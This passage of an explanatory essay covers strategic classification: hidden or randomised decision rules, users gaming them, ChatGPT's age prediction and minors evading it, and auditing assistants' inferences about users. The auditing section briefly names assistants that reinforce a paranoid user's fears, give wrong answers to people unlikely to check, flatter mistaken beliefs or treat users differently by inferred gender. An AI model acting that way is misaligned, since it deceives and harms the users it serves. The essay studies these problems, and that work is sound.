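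Björkegren and colleagues write that companies usually keep their rule secret and, when people work out parts of it, retrain it on the changed behaviour. This depends on noticing the change, and a social media company may need years to discover that foreign actors have gamed its ranking. The cycle of gaming and retraining may also never stabilise. Some places also limit secrecy by law. In the European Union, for example, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic" of an automated decision.

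Rules also leak. In 2020 Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". In Germany, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. Sometimes people change their answers after only a hint that something affects how they are classified. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer.

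### Learning the rule from other people's results

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a company that has prepared for gaming but still hides its rule. Users see how the company classified some other people, infer a rule from those examples and respond to that. The price of opacity is the extra error this causes the company:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

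Here *f* is the company's rule and *f̂* is the rule that users believe it applies. The first term is the share of people whom *f* misclassifies when they respond to *f̂*, and the second is the share it misclassifies when they know *f*. If the difference is positive, the company would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

If people guess a hidden threshold slightly wrong, the company can end up rejecting every qualified person. In the earlier example with scores between 0 and 1, nobody will raise their score by more than 0.5, so a published threshold of 1.0 lets in exactly the qualified people, who start at 0.5 or above. Suppose the company hides the threshold and people think it is 0.9. Those who start between 0.4 and 0.9 raise their scores only to 0.9, and those between 0.9 and 1.0 don't raise theirs because they think they have already passed. The company rejects both groups, which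 together include every qualified person.

The result is very different if the company never raised its threshold:

| What people do | Correct decisions, threshold 0.5 | Correct decisions, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the true threshold | 50% | 100% |
| Guess 0.1 too low | 100% | 50% |
| Guess 0.1 too high (if scores can exceed 1) | 60% | 90% |
| Nothing | 100% | 50% |

Hiding an ordinary threshold helps because it stops unqualified people from reaching it. But a raised threshold works only if qualified people know how far they have to go, so if a company both raises its threshold and hides it, the two defences undermine each other.

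Ghalme and colleagues explain why a small misunderstanding of the rule does so much damage. Only a tenth of the population starts between 0.9 and 1.0, where the guess and the real rule disagree. But people who respond to a rule stop just past the point where they think it will accept them, so many more end up in that gap. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever secrecy changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the rule would misclassify if everyone knew it. They also found simulated data in which the price was negative, so publishing the rule isn't always better.

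They then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, to simulate how borrowers would change six features, such as their available credit. When each borrower had only a few examples to learn from, secrecy lowered the company's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples, far more than a real borrower would study, secrecy still lowered it by about 4 points.

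Hiding the classifier hurt some borrowers more than others. Ghalme and colleagues used data from Prosper's former social network to simulate borrowers who learned from the results of their real friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have got a loan without changing her application, but the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew. She concluded that she had to change it, and the lender refused her because of the change. Another could have qualified with modest effort, but she had few connections to learn from, so she overestimated the effort and gave up.

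The company would not have this difficulty if it could predict what users would infer about its rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that it could then train the rule to account for how users respond to the version they infer, with guarantees like those for a published rule. In practice, hiding the rule also makes users' responses harder to predict.

### When people remember old rules

The loan simulation uses a fixed rule, but companies retrain their classifiers. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a designer who updates the rule as people arrive one by one. Each person knows the past rules but not the current one, much as university applicants may know earlier years' cutoffs. People respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule has *γ* times the weight of the one after it.

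*γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how long people's memories are. If *γ* is 0.5 and there have been many rules, the latest rule has half the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If *γ* is 0.9, the latest has only a tenth. The number of past rules that matter is roughly 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 2 when *γ* is 0.5 and 10 when *γ* is 0.9.

Suppose an assistant has long given fuller answers to people who write formally, and the company discovers it should reward precise questions instead. Each user can do either but not both. Users switch at once if the company announces the change; otherwise they keep writing formally until the new rule outweighs the old one in their memory. After *n* rounds the new rule has weight 1 − *γⁿ*, which passes one half after 7 rounds when *γ* is 0.9 and after 69 when *γ* is 0.99. Until then the company misclassifies all of these users,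 even though its rule is now correct.

The other symbol, *k*_in, is the largest number of starting points from which people can end up looking the same. If a pharmacist, a nurse, a medical student and a worried parent can all write a message that reads like a pharmacist's, that message has four possible origins, and *k*_in is 4 as long as no other message has more.

The number of groups that send the same kind of message matters when the designer is trying to learn from mistakes. Suppose the assistant gives everyone a short answer, and the company doesn't yet know that nurses need a longer one. If users know that no wording will help, they write as usual, and the company can learn from a nurse's complaint that nurses need the longer answer. If users think that sounding like a pharmacist might help, all four groups may send the same kind of message. The company then learns from a complaint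 only that one of the four groups got the wrong answer, so it may need about four times as many mistakes to learn the same thing.

Shao and colleagues prove that keeping each rule secret instead of publishing it can multiply the designer's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*) in some situations and by *k*_in in others. They give a method that limits the increase to about the product of these two factors, but they do not know whether both can apply in full at once. The *k*_in factor also appears under a published rule if people change their features when they have nothing to gain.

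These results describe the worst case, in which an adversary chooses who arrives and when, so an ordinary population might cause far fewer mistakes. The lower bounds cover only deterministic methods, which always choose the same rule after the same history. They also assume that some available rule would make no mistakes once people had adapted to it.

The most doubtful assumption for assistants is that people who don't know the current rule still try to satisfy it. Many users would just ask their question. But people who experiment can be worse for the designer than people who follow the average. Shao and colleagues describe a case in which users sometimes try what looks like their second-best option, and mistakes never stop accumulating, even if the designer already has the right rule.

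### Why secrecy still worked in Kenya

The Kenyan participants had much less to learn from than the people in these models, since they had no record of past rules and could not reuse a rule they had already seen. The experiment therefore measured the effect of secrecy while the rules remain hidden, whereas Ghalme et al. and Shao et al. study what happens when people have enough information to respond to a classifier but too little to do so correctly.

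The rules also differed in that a borrower who falls just short of a hidden threshold gets nothing, whereas the Kenyan payments rose or fell gradually with each call or text. Even the robust Kenyan rule, unlike the threshold of 1.0 in the table, didn't require extra effort from high earners, so it still worked when people did nothing.

Designers can prepare for a leak by using a robust rule, one built to withstand gaming, and they lose little accuracy if no leak occurs. For income, Björkegren and colleagues predict an error of $3.57 for a secret standard rule and $3.58 for a secret robust one. They estimate that if the rules leak, the robust rule's error is nearly 30 cents lower than the standard rule's.

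### Telling people part of the truth

A company can also reveal part of its rule. An employer might tell applicants which topics an interview will cover, and a lender might say that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives both examples, and assumes that people already have beliefs about the rule and that everything the company says is true.

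In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only people at 1.9 or above are qualified. Raising a score by one point takes as much effort as acceptance is worth. The best threshold the company can publish is 2, the top of the scale, but everyone who starts above 1 gains by raising their score to reach it. The company wrongly accepts those between 1 and 1.9, and only 55% of its decisions are correct.

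Now suppose people think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. The company confirms that it is one of the two but doesn't say which. Someone at 1.5 can move up by 0.3 for a 90% chance of acceptance or by 0.5 to be certain. The extra 0.2 isn't worth it to remove a 10% risk, so they stop at 1.8 and the company, whose threshold is actually 2, rejects them. Someone at 1.95 has to move up by only 0.05 to remove the same risk, which is worth it. Everyone between 1.9 and 2 also moves up to 2, and nobody below 1.9 does, so all the decisions are correct.

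This success depends on a mistaken belief. People who start between 0.9 and 1.8, who make up 45% of the population, go to the trouble of reaching 1.8 and get nothing for it. They would probably stop once they had heard about enough rejections. The company's statement doesn't change what people already believed, so in this example saying nothing would work equally well.

If people insist on certainty, everyone above 1 would go to 2, and accuracy would fall back to 55%. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that people are this cautious but let the company choose which possible rules to announce. For example, an employer could say that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, and then test only one. Applicants who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both, which is easiest for those who are already good at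 both.

In one simulation, no single linear rule could separate the qualified people from the rest. A published rule designed to withstand gaming was 88.4% accurate. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. Hiding only the threshold helped less, because it only increases the effort people need to change their features.

Few people would go to great lengths to guarantee a slightly better answer from an assistant. They are more likely to try something easy and see whether it works, as in Cohen and colleagues' model, so a vague description of the rule would deter them less than it would a cautious job applicant.

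### Adding chance

Instead of hiding a rule, a designer can make its outcome partly random. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with two scores. Half the population has a score of 2 and is qualified, and the other half has a score of 1 and isn't. The effort of moving from 1 to 2 is half as large as the benefit of being accepted. Any rule without randomness gets half its decisions wrong, because if it accepts only people at 2, the unqualified half moves there too.

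If the designer instead accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1, moving up raises a person's chance of acceptance by one half. That gain exactly offsets the effort of moving, so nobody has a reason to move. Accuracy rises to 75%, even though people know the whole rule.

However, the designer has a reason to break its promise to randomise. Once everyone has chosen not to move, it could reject everyone at 1 and get every decision right. If people expect this, they move, and the benefit disappears. Braverman and Garg prove that no randomised rule can beat the best fixed rule unless the designer commits to it. Institutions may also have a legal duty to treat identical applicants the same way.

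Assistants pose a further problem because users can ask again. If an assistant gave the detailed answer to half of the people who didn't seem to be pharmacists, Alice could repeat her paracetamol question until she got it.

Braverman and Garg also suggest blurring the information that the designer receives. This is easier to commit to, since a designer can't later use details they never had. In some of their examples, noise makes a rule more accurate and equalises accuracy between groups that find manipulation easier and groups that find it harder. A company that runs an AI assistant could similarly give its classifier only a rough summary of a conversation, though honest users would then get a rougher estimate too.

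### What a live score teaches

A live score makes the rule easier to learn, because a user can change one thing in a message and watch the percentage. Adding an emoji to the neutral message from the August experiment would typically lower the score for "male" by about 5 points, so the user would see immediately that emoji affect the score, and in which direction. If the effects simply added up, a user could test ten writing habits with eleven messages, one as a baseline and one for each habit.

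Someone who sees only the label "male" learns much less from the same effort. Flipping the label would take five changes as large as the one from the emoji, and the first four would have no visible effect. After one or two attempts, the user might reasonably conclude that emoji don't matter.

Delaying updates has a similar effect. If the label updates once a week, dozens of messages may have contributed to a change, and the user can't tell which one caused it. Random error in the displayed percentage would also slow users down. With a typical error of 10 points, a user would need about 30 readings of each version to distinguish a 5-point fall from chance.

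Faster learning by users isn't always bad for the company. In Shao and colleagues' model, many mistakes happen because people are still responding to old rules. After the company retrains its classifier, users who can see a live score could notice the change within a few messages, while users who rely on old tips would keep following them.

### What people do without a display

Users can still find evidence of how the assistant classifies them when the display is removed, because they see its answers. They can ask a question twice under different descriptions of themselves, compare the replies, and share what they find. The Reddit users who exchanged ways to avoid flattery had no display of what ChatGPT inferred about them. Forum users can pool far more examples than one person could collect, so secrecy hinders isolated users more than well-connected ones, as it did among the simulated borrowers.

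Much of this advice will be wrong or will apply to a different model. Users who follow it will have less success gaming the assistant, but they may still make its user model less accurate. Goergen and colleagues' participants, for example, adapted to a preference they only assumed the AI had. If Alice hears from a colleague that assistants take directors more seriously, she may start signing her messages as one. She may get no better answers, but the assistant now has her rank wrong, and without a display she can't see how the false title has changed its other estimates.

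Hiding the label also prevents users from correcting it. In the earlier hypothetical case where users wanted the right label, letting them change it reduced the error rate from 15% to 6%. A company that hid the label to stop a few people from gaming it would lose most of that improvement.

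## When the classification protects people or controls access

Letting users correct a label makes it more accurate when they want to be classified correctly. A service that protects minors can't count on this, because some minors it has correctly identified want the label removed. OpenAI has had this problem since January 2026, when it began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18.

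### How ChatGPT estimates age

*Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which OpenAI published at the launch, lists four of the signals the company uses: how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's November help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. Neither page gives the weight of any signal.

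OpenAI's system can override the date of birth a user enters at sign-up, and can move a current user out of the adult version. When OpenAI is unsure of a person's age, it applies the safeguards for minors.

Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed these accounts in ChatGPT for Teens, along with those of people who say they are 13 to 17. This version limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and content about extreme dieting. When a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, the chatbot can steer them towards working through the problem in steps, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that in this version the model shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). A 16-year-old who wants quick answers or a companion therefore has a reason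 to prefer being classified as an adult.

That 16-year-old learns very little from the display. A settings page shows whether ChatGPT treats the account holder as under 18 or as an adult, but it gives no score or reasons, and users can't edit their date of birth there. When the system moves someone out of the adult version, OpenAI emails them and prompts them to verify their age.

This account label is separate from the estimate of age that a language model forms during a chat. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes probes on Llama 3.2 3B, the small open model used in the August experiment. When a different kind of user took over a conversation, the model's estimate typically adjusted within about one turn. An estimate based on months of account history need not change that quickly. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*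 found several of the teen safeguards unreliable in 2026. Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) reports that the chatbot could acknowledge a child's age while the account stayed in the adult category. A dashboard of the chat could therefore show a teenager's age correctly without showing which safeguards apply.

### Errors that people report and errors that they don't

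OpenAI's pages give no error rates, but the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises that report, gives a figure of about 100 million under-18 ChatGPT users a week, so 12% would be about 12 million people. OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, and the current rate may be lower.

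The same report shows that the benefit of being labelled an adult can change quickly. OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" that would have allowed erotic chats, and its wellbeing advisers warned that minors would find ways past the restrictions. The company postponed the feature indefinitely in March. If it had launched, many more teenagers would have had a reason to want the adult label, and a detector tested before the launch would have faced users who were trying harder to fool it.

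There are anecdotes about adults being classified as minors, but no figure for how often it happens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who were put in the teen version, and suggests the cause may have been new accounts, late-night use or questions about topics that interest teenagers. Even a low error rate would affect many people. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If about 900 million of them are adults, a 1% error rate would put about 9 million adults in the teen version.

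An adult who asks which wine goes with fish and gets a reply meant for a child will probably complain, but a 15-year-old with an adult account probably won't report the error. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that if ChatGPT moves a teenager to an adult account by mistake, only the teenager, not a parent, can verify their age to keep the protections. Correcting the mistake therefore depends on someone who may prefer the adult account.

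Some adults misclassified as teens also have a reason not to complain, since OpenAI shows no ads in the teen version. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for recipes might notice the mistake and decide to leave it. Complaints therefore undercount both kinds of error, though they miss many more minors misclassified as adults than adults misclassified as teens.

### If a fifth of the detected minors adapt

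None of these sources measures how many minors change their behaviour to escape the label. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are minors, and its detector finds 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. If a fifth of the minors it had found then avoid detection by changing their behaviour, the number of minors it misses rises from 100 to 280.

| | Before anyone adapts | After a fifth of those found adapt |
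|---|---|---|
| Minors found | 900 | 720 |
| Minors missed | 100 | 280 |
| Adults wrongly placed in the teen version | 450 | 450 |
| Share of teen-version users who are adults | 33% | 38% |

The detection rate falls from 90% to 72%, which may not sound disastrous, but the number of minors without protection nearly triples. If *d* is the share of minors the detector would find when nobody adapts, and *a* is the share of those who then adapt successfully, the share it still finds is

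d × (1 − a)

Making the detector stricter raises *d*, but has little effect on people who have learned to get past it. If *a* stays at one fifth, even a detector that flagged every minor at first would end up flagging only 80% of them. Suppose the company raises *d* from 90% to 95%, and this doubles the share of adults it wrongly flags to 10%. It would find 40 more minors and put 450 more adults in the teen version.

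The teenagers who adapt are also unlikely to be typical, because those who badly want something the teen version restricts have the most reason to adapt. They may include many of the teenagers the restrictions are meant to protect. If the fifth who adapt had half of the risky conversations among the minors found, and the missed minors were no riskier than average, the share of risky conversations covered by the restrictions would fall from 90% to 45%.

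The company might not notice if minors disguised their habits to evade its age detector. The easiest minors to test the detector on are those who gave their real age at sign-up, since the company already knows they are under 18. But they are in the teen version whatever the detector estimates, so they have no reason to disguise their habits. The detector could still find 90% of them while finding far fewer of the minors who gave a false age.

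### Why a document is better evidence than a sentence

Typing "I'm 34" is as easy for a 15-year-old as for a 34-year-old. Useful evidence has to be easy for people making a true claim and hard for people making a false one. If *C*ₜ is the cost of backing up a true claim, *C*_f the cost of backing up a false one, and *G* the gain from the adult label, the evidence separates the two groups when

C_t < G < C_f

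Asking for an identity document hinders people who lie about their age much more than it hinders most people who tell the truth. An adult who has a passport needs only a few minutes to show it. Showing a false date of birth is much harder, because governments do their own checks before issuing a passport and may prosecute anyone who forges one. Making the process harder for everyone doesn't have this effect, because it adds work for both groups.

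ChatGPT users appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. If it asks for both, Persona also compares the face with the photo on the document. A document is stronger evidence because it shows a date of birth, while a selfie alone gives only another estimate of age, this time from the user's face instead of their habits. That estimate should work well for a 50-year-old, but faces differ little between 17 and 19, where the decision is hardest.

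The adult who verifies gives up mostly privacy. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar would rather cancel the subscription than send a selfie. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimate of age, though that is still more than the yes-or-no answer TechRadar described earlier in the year. Verification also has one privacy benefit, because OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. An adult who prefers a single check to continuing analysis of their habits might verify even if the label is already right, if that option is available.

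Age verification isn't open to everyone. In January OpenAI promised wrongly classified adults a fast, simple way to confirm their age. By November, people moved out of the adult version by an updated age prediction could verify at any time, but for others availability varied by account. OpenAI lets adults use either an accepted document or a working camera, but some may have neither.

Adults who can't or won't verify their age are worse off when other adults appeal. In the example above, the teen version holds 720 minors and 450 adults after some minors have adapted, so 62% of its users are minors. If 300 of the adults verify and leave, the share rises to 83%. An adult who stays because they dislike sending selfies then looks more like a minor, although nothing about them has changed. A company that assumed unverified users were minors would be right more often, but its mistakes would fall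 on the adults who find it hardest to prove their age.

An adult might also try to avoid the procedure by changing their habits. Suppose a secondary-school maths teacher asks about quadratic equations every evening and fears that the system will classify her as a pupil. If she starts mentioning her mortgage and the classes she teaches, she makes the classification more accurate, so she isn't gaming it. But she has still had to change what she talks about to suit a detector whose rule she doesn't know.

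### Letting an employer vouch for a profession

OpenAI describes ChatGPT for Teachers as a service for educators and school districts in which the institution manages access. A school already knows who works there, so a teacher on its staff has to prove almost nothing, while an outsider can't get in just by claiming to teach. This meets the condition in the inequality without requiring anyone to submit a passport photo.

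But when access depends on a school, only the people the school employs and manages accounts for can get it, which excludes some people who teach. A private tutor or a parent teaching at home may need the same help and have no institution to vouch for them. A company could accept other evidence from them, but it would then have to decide for itself what counts as teaching instead of relying on the school.

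The stakes are higher in medicine. Suppose an assistant gave detailed dosing information, without the usual explanations, only to people whose pharmacist registration it had checked. Alice would fail the check and get the ordinary answer about paracetamol, including the warning, so the restriction would protect her from the consequences of her lie. But pharmacists who had trained abroad or let their registration lapse might lose the service, even if they knew the subject well.

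A registration number also shows only that a person once qualified, not that they know this particular drug or are asking for professional reasons. A registered pharmacist with a fever at three in the morning may need the warning as much as Alice does. Verification makes a false claim harder to sustain, but the shorter answer can still be unsafe for some people whose claims are true.

### Reading the user model to find faults in the assistant

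Providers use labels to decide what people may do, but auditors can also use them to check how the assistant behaves. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. An assistant might also give wrong answers to people who seem unlikely to check them, agree with mistaken beliefs it expects the user to hold, or treat people differently based on the gender it infers. To recognise any of these faults, an auditor needs to know what the assistant inferred about the user.

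Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce define that belief by its effects. They take a conversation and add a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence. If the model directs the user to an office in Tokyo, its "revealed belief" is that the user lives in Japan. A second language model reads several replies and estimates how likely each is to assume a given value, *a*. The average of these estimates, *p(a)*, is the strength of the belief in *a*.

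They then built a training set from invented users with known attributes. An example stayed in only if the intended value came out as the most likely one and also passed the test

p(a) > p₀(a) + 0.01

where *p₀(a)* is the strength of the same belief when the model knows nothing about the user. Without this test, a model that assumes everyone is American would seem to have inferred it from the evidence.

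They trained a decoder on up to 110,000 such examples. The decoder is a copy of the language model that takes the original's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor can ask it what nationality the model has inferred for the user. A probe must be trained separately for each attribute, whereas the decoder can also answer questions about attributes it wasn't trained on.

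The harder test used real conversations from PRISM, a collection whose participants had stated their gender in a survey. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the decoder matched people's stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a probe trained on people's stated gender. An auditor needs to detect the model's belief because its answers depend on that belief, even when it is wrong.

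Asking the model directly worked much worse with the 70-billion-parameter version. That model gave the right gender 26% of the time in free-form answers and 6% in multiple choice, while the decoder reached 47%. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

In real chats, they could measure revealed beliefs only for gender and only in the smaller model, because the added questions tended to create the belief they were supposed to uncover. For example, when asked to write a story about the user, Llama nearly always made the main character a woman. The Transluce group has since trained decoders directly on predicting what a model will do (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Predictive Concept Decoders*).

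### When the users in an audit are in disguise

Even a perfect decoder would report Alice as a pharmacist after her false claim, because it reports how the model classifies her. An auditor looking for careless answers to laypeople would then group her conversation with those of professionals, where a short reply without the warning looks suitable, and would miss the dangerous omission.

Disguises can also make a bias look smaller. Suppose an assistant's answers score 4.0 out of 5 when it believes the user is a man and 3.5 when it believes the user is a woman, and at first it is always right. If 40 of 100 women learn to pass as men, the average for women rises to

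0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 3.7

An auditor who compares users by their real gender now finds a gap of 0.3 instead of 0.5, even though the assistant hasn't improved.

Sorting the same conversations by the model's belief gives the full gap of 0.5 if the two groups ask similar questions, which is a good reason to use a decoder. But the auditor would count only 60 people in the worse-treated group and miss the 40 who had to disguise themselves. A safer way to measure the bias is to change the model's belief within a single conversation and compare the two answers, because the result doesn't depend on users being honest. To count the people the bias affects, the auditor still needs to know which group each user actually belongs to.

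Checking whether the model's beliefs are accurate is even harder. PRISM's participants answered the survey for researchers and had little reason to lie. An auditor of a commercial assistant might have only the user's stored profile to check the beliefs against, and a user who gives false information in the chat may have put it in the profile too. The auditor would then score a false belief as correct because it matches the profile.

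### What users can see that auditors can't

Almost all users know their own age and gender, so they can check an assistant's labels for them. A 60-year-old who is shown the label "adolescent" can spot the error at once, while an auditor reading the transcript might find the label plausible. Choi and colleagues suggest using their readouts in displays of this kind. Participants found biases in TalkTuner that its designers hadn't expected, which is an early sign that such displays can work.

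Users also have the advantage of numbers. Suppose a million people see a display, a tenth of them see something wrong, and one in a hundred of those reports it. The company gets 1,000 reports, more than most auditors could produce by reading conversations one at a time. But many of the reports would concern faults in the display. With a decoder as accurate as the one tested on PRISM, about 39 people in 100 would see the wrong gender, and for about 27 in 100 the label wouldn't match the model's own classification. Someone would have to separate the display's errors from the model's before blaming the assistant.

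How much to trust a user's report of an error depends on what the user gains from it. A user who says that her displayed age is 20 years too low, when the age affects only her exercise plans, has no obvious reason to lie. A user in the teen version who says her displayed age is too low might also be telling the truth, but the company would want to see a document proving her age. Displays are therefore most useful for finding errors in the labels that people have least reason to game. For protective classifications, they mostly bring in complaints from the people being restricted.

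Reports about answers are easier to check than reports about people. If a user who says she is a woman reports getting a fuller reply after setting her gender to male, an auditor can ask the same question under both settings and compare the replies, without needing to know whether she is a woman or why she changed the setting.

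## What happens when adapted behaviour trains the next model

A company that learns of a fault in its assistant can try to correct it in the next version. But the company may train that version on what people wrote, rated and edited while using the current one, and some of those people have adapted to it. One user's false description can therefore affect the answers other people get later.

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a route planner whose suggested fastest route becomes congested if enough drivers take it. Predictions can also bring about what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely, as Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues point out in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

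### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once a model with those parameters is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on one piece of data *z*, its performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

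A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces any better. Checking for optimality means testing every model on the data it would itself produce. A company normally has only the data from its current model, which is enough to check for stability, so ordinary retraining leads at best to a stable model.

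In the earlier example of scores between 0 and 1, retraining can stop far from the optimal threshold. A published threshold of 1.0 is optimal because it made every decision correct. Suppose a company instead starts at 0.5 and raises the threshold slightly whenever most of the people scoring exactly at it turn out to be unqualified. At 0.6, those people started between 0.1 and 0.6, and four fifths of them are unqualified, so the company raises the threshold again. At 0.75, they started between 0.25 and 0.75, and half are qualified, so retraining stops with a quarter of all decisions wrong.

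An optimal model can also make exaggerated forecasts, which Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A company that judged its user model only by its prediction error could likewise gain from making users behave more like their labels.

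### Why the prediction settles at 20

Suppose an assistant predicts how many technical terms health professionals use per 1,000 words. People who described themselves as professionals used to average 10. Now that they know about the prediction, they add terms in proportion to it:

observed average = 10 + ε × current prediction

Each time the company retrains, it sets the next prediction to the average it has just observed.

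| Round of retraining | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | Keeps growing |

When ε is 0.5, each step is half as large as the one before, and the prediction approaches 20. The company's checks then look perfect, because it predicts 20 terms and observes 20. But 20 is the number people use now that they have adapted to this assistant. They used 10 before, and the latest data don't show that. When ε is 1.2, each step is larger than the last, so the prediction never settles.

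Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift when the parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum sharpness with which the error rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the parameters or the data change. When the data shift, the best fit moves less if γ is high and can move further if β is high. For squared error, as in the example, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1.

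If ε reaches γ/β, retraining may never settle. When Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could change three of their ten recorded features, retraining settled in some cases and not in others. Large neural networks don't meet the theorem's condition on γ, so the theorem is only a guide to what might happen with assistants.

Some systems have no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which people do the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining alternates between two answers forever. An age detector could cycle in a similar way. If it relies on late-night use, teenagers who want the adult version stop chatting at night. The retrained detector then no longer uses the hour, the teenagers return to their old habits, and the hour becomes informative again.

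### Working back to the original behaviour

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. He assumes that part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. In the example, it is the 10. Under this assumption, adding a penalty for large predictions makes retraining converge however strongly people respond. With ε at 1.2, for instance, a company could divide each new prediction by 1.5, and the predictions would settle at about 33.

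That is even further from 10, but Hardt shows that a company can recover the original figure from two rounds of retraining. In the column that keeps growing, the prediction rises by 12 and then by 14.4. The second increase is 1.2 times the first, so ε is 1.2. Subtracting 1.2 times the previous prediction, 10, from the prediction of 22 leaves the original 10.

The method requires ε to stay the same, which is doubtful while people are still learning from a display. If ε rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between rounds, the predictions would be 10, 15 and 22, and the same calculation would put the original average at 1 instead of 10. Users may also be responding to something other than the model that the company retrains. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) extends the theory to models that differ from the ones people respond to. A simplified dashboard would create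 such a difference, and if the company updated the assistant but not the dashboard, users would keep adapting to the old dashboard.

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves rankings better than absolute values. That is reassuring if everyone responds equally, but his equations allow the response to vary. Suppose users of a phone app without a display average 12 technical terms and don't adapt, while users of a website with a display start at an average of 10 and respond with an ε of 0.5. The model will eventually predict 12 for the app users and 20 for the website users, which reverses their order. Anyone who reads the number of terms as a sign of expertise will then underrate the app users.

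### When a cue loses its meaning

Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are pharmacists. At first all 20 mention their job and 5 other users falsely claim to be pharmacists, so 80% of the claims are true. Then word spreads that pharmacists get shorter answers, and false claims rise to 60, so only 25% of the claims are true.

If the company checks users' claims to be pharmacists against a professional register, the next model learns to discount those claims, and real pharmacists get the long explanations again even though their own behaviour hasn't changed. If the company takes edited profiles at face value, the model learns that pharmacists write the way the 60 impostors do. Someone like Alice, who never claimed to be a pharmacist, might then lose the warning about paracetamol because she writes like the impostors.

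Claiming to be a pharmacist can even become slight evidence that a user isn't one. If pharmacists see that the claim no longer helps and only one of the 20 still makes it, 1 of the 61 claims is true, or 1.6%, while pharmacists are 2% of all users.

Something similar has happened to cover letters. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs, gave some of its members a button that writes a letter tailored to the job. Employers can't see who used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured how closely the wording of about 5 million letters matched the job posts. Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact people whose letters matched well, but afterwards this link was 52% weaker.

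The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers apparently became less impressed by tailoring in general, which hurt people who had tailored their own letters. Some people who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT instead, so the 36% drop probably didn't fall entirely on honest writers. For job offers, the link turned negative among letters written with the button.

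Employers also began to rely more on reputation scores from past work. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. An assistant that stopped trusting wording and relied on long account histories could put new users at the same disadvantage. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin, 2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

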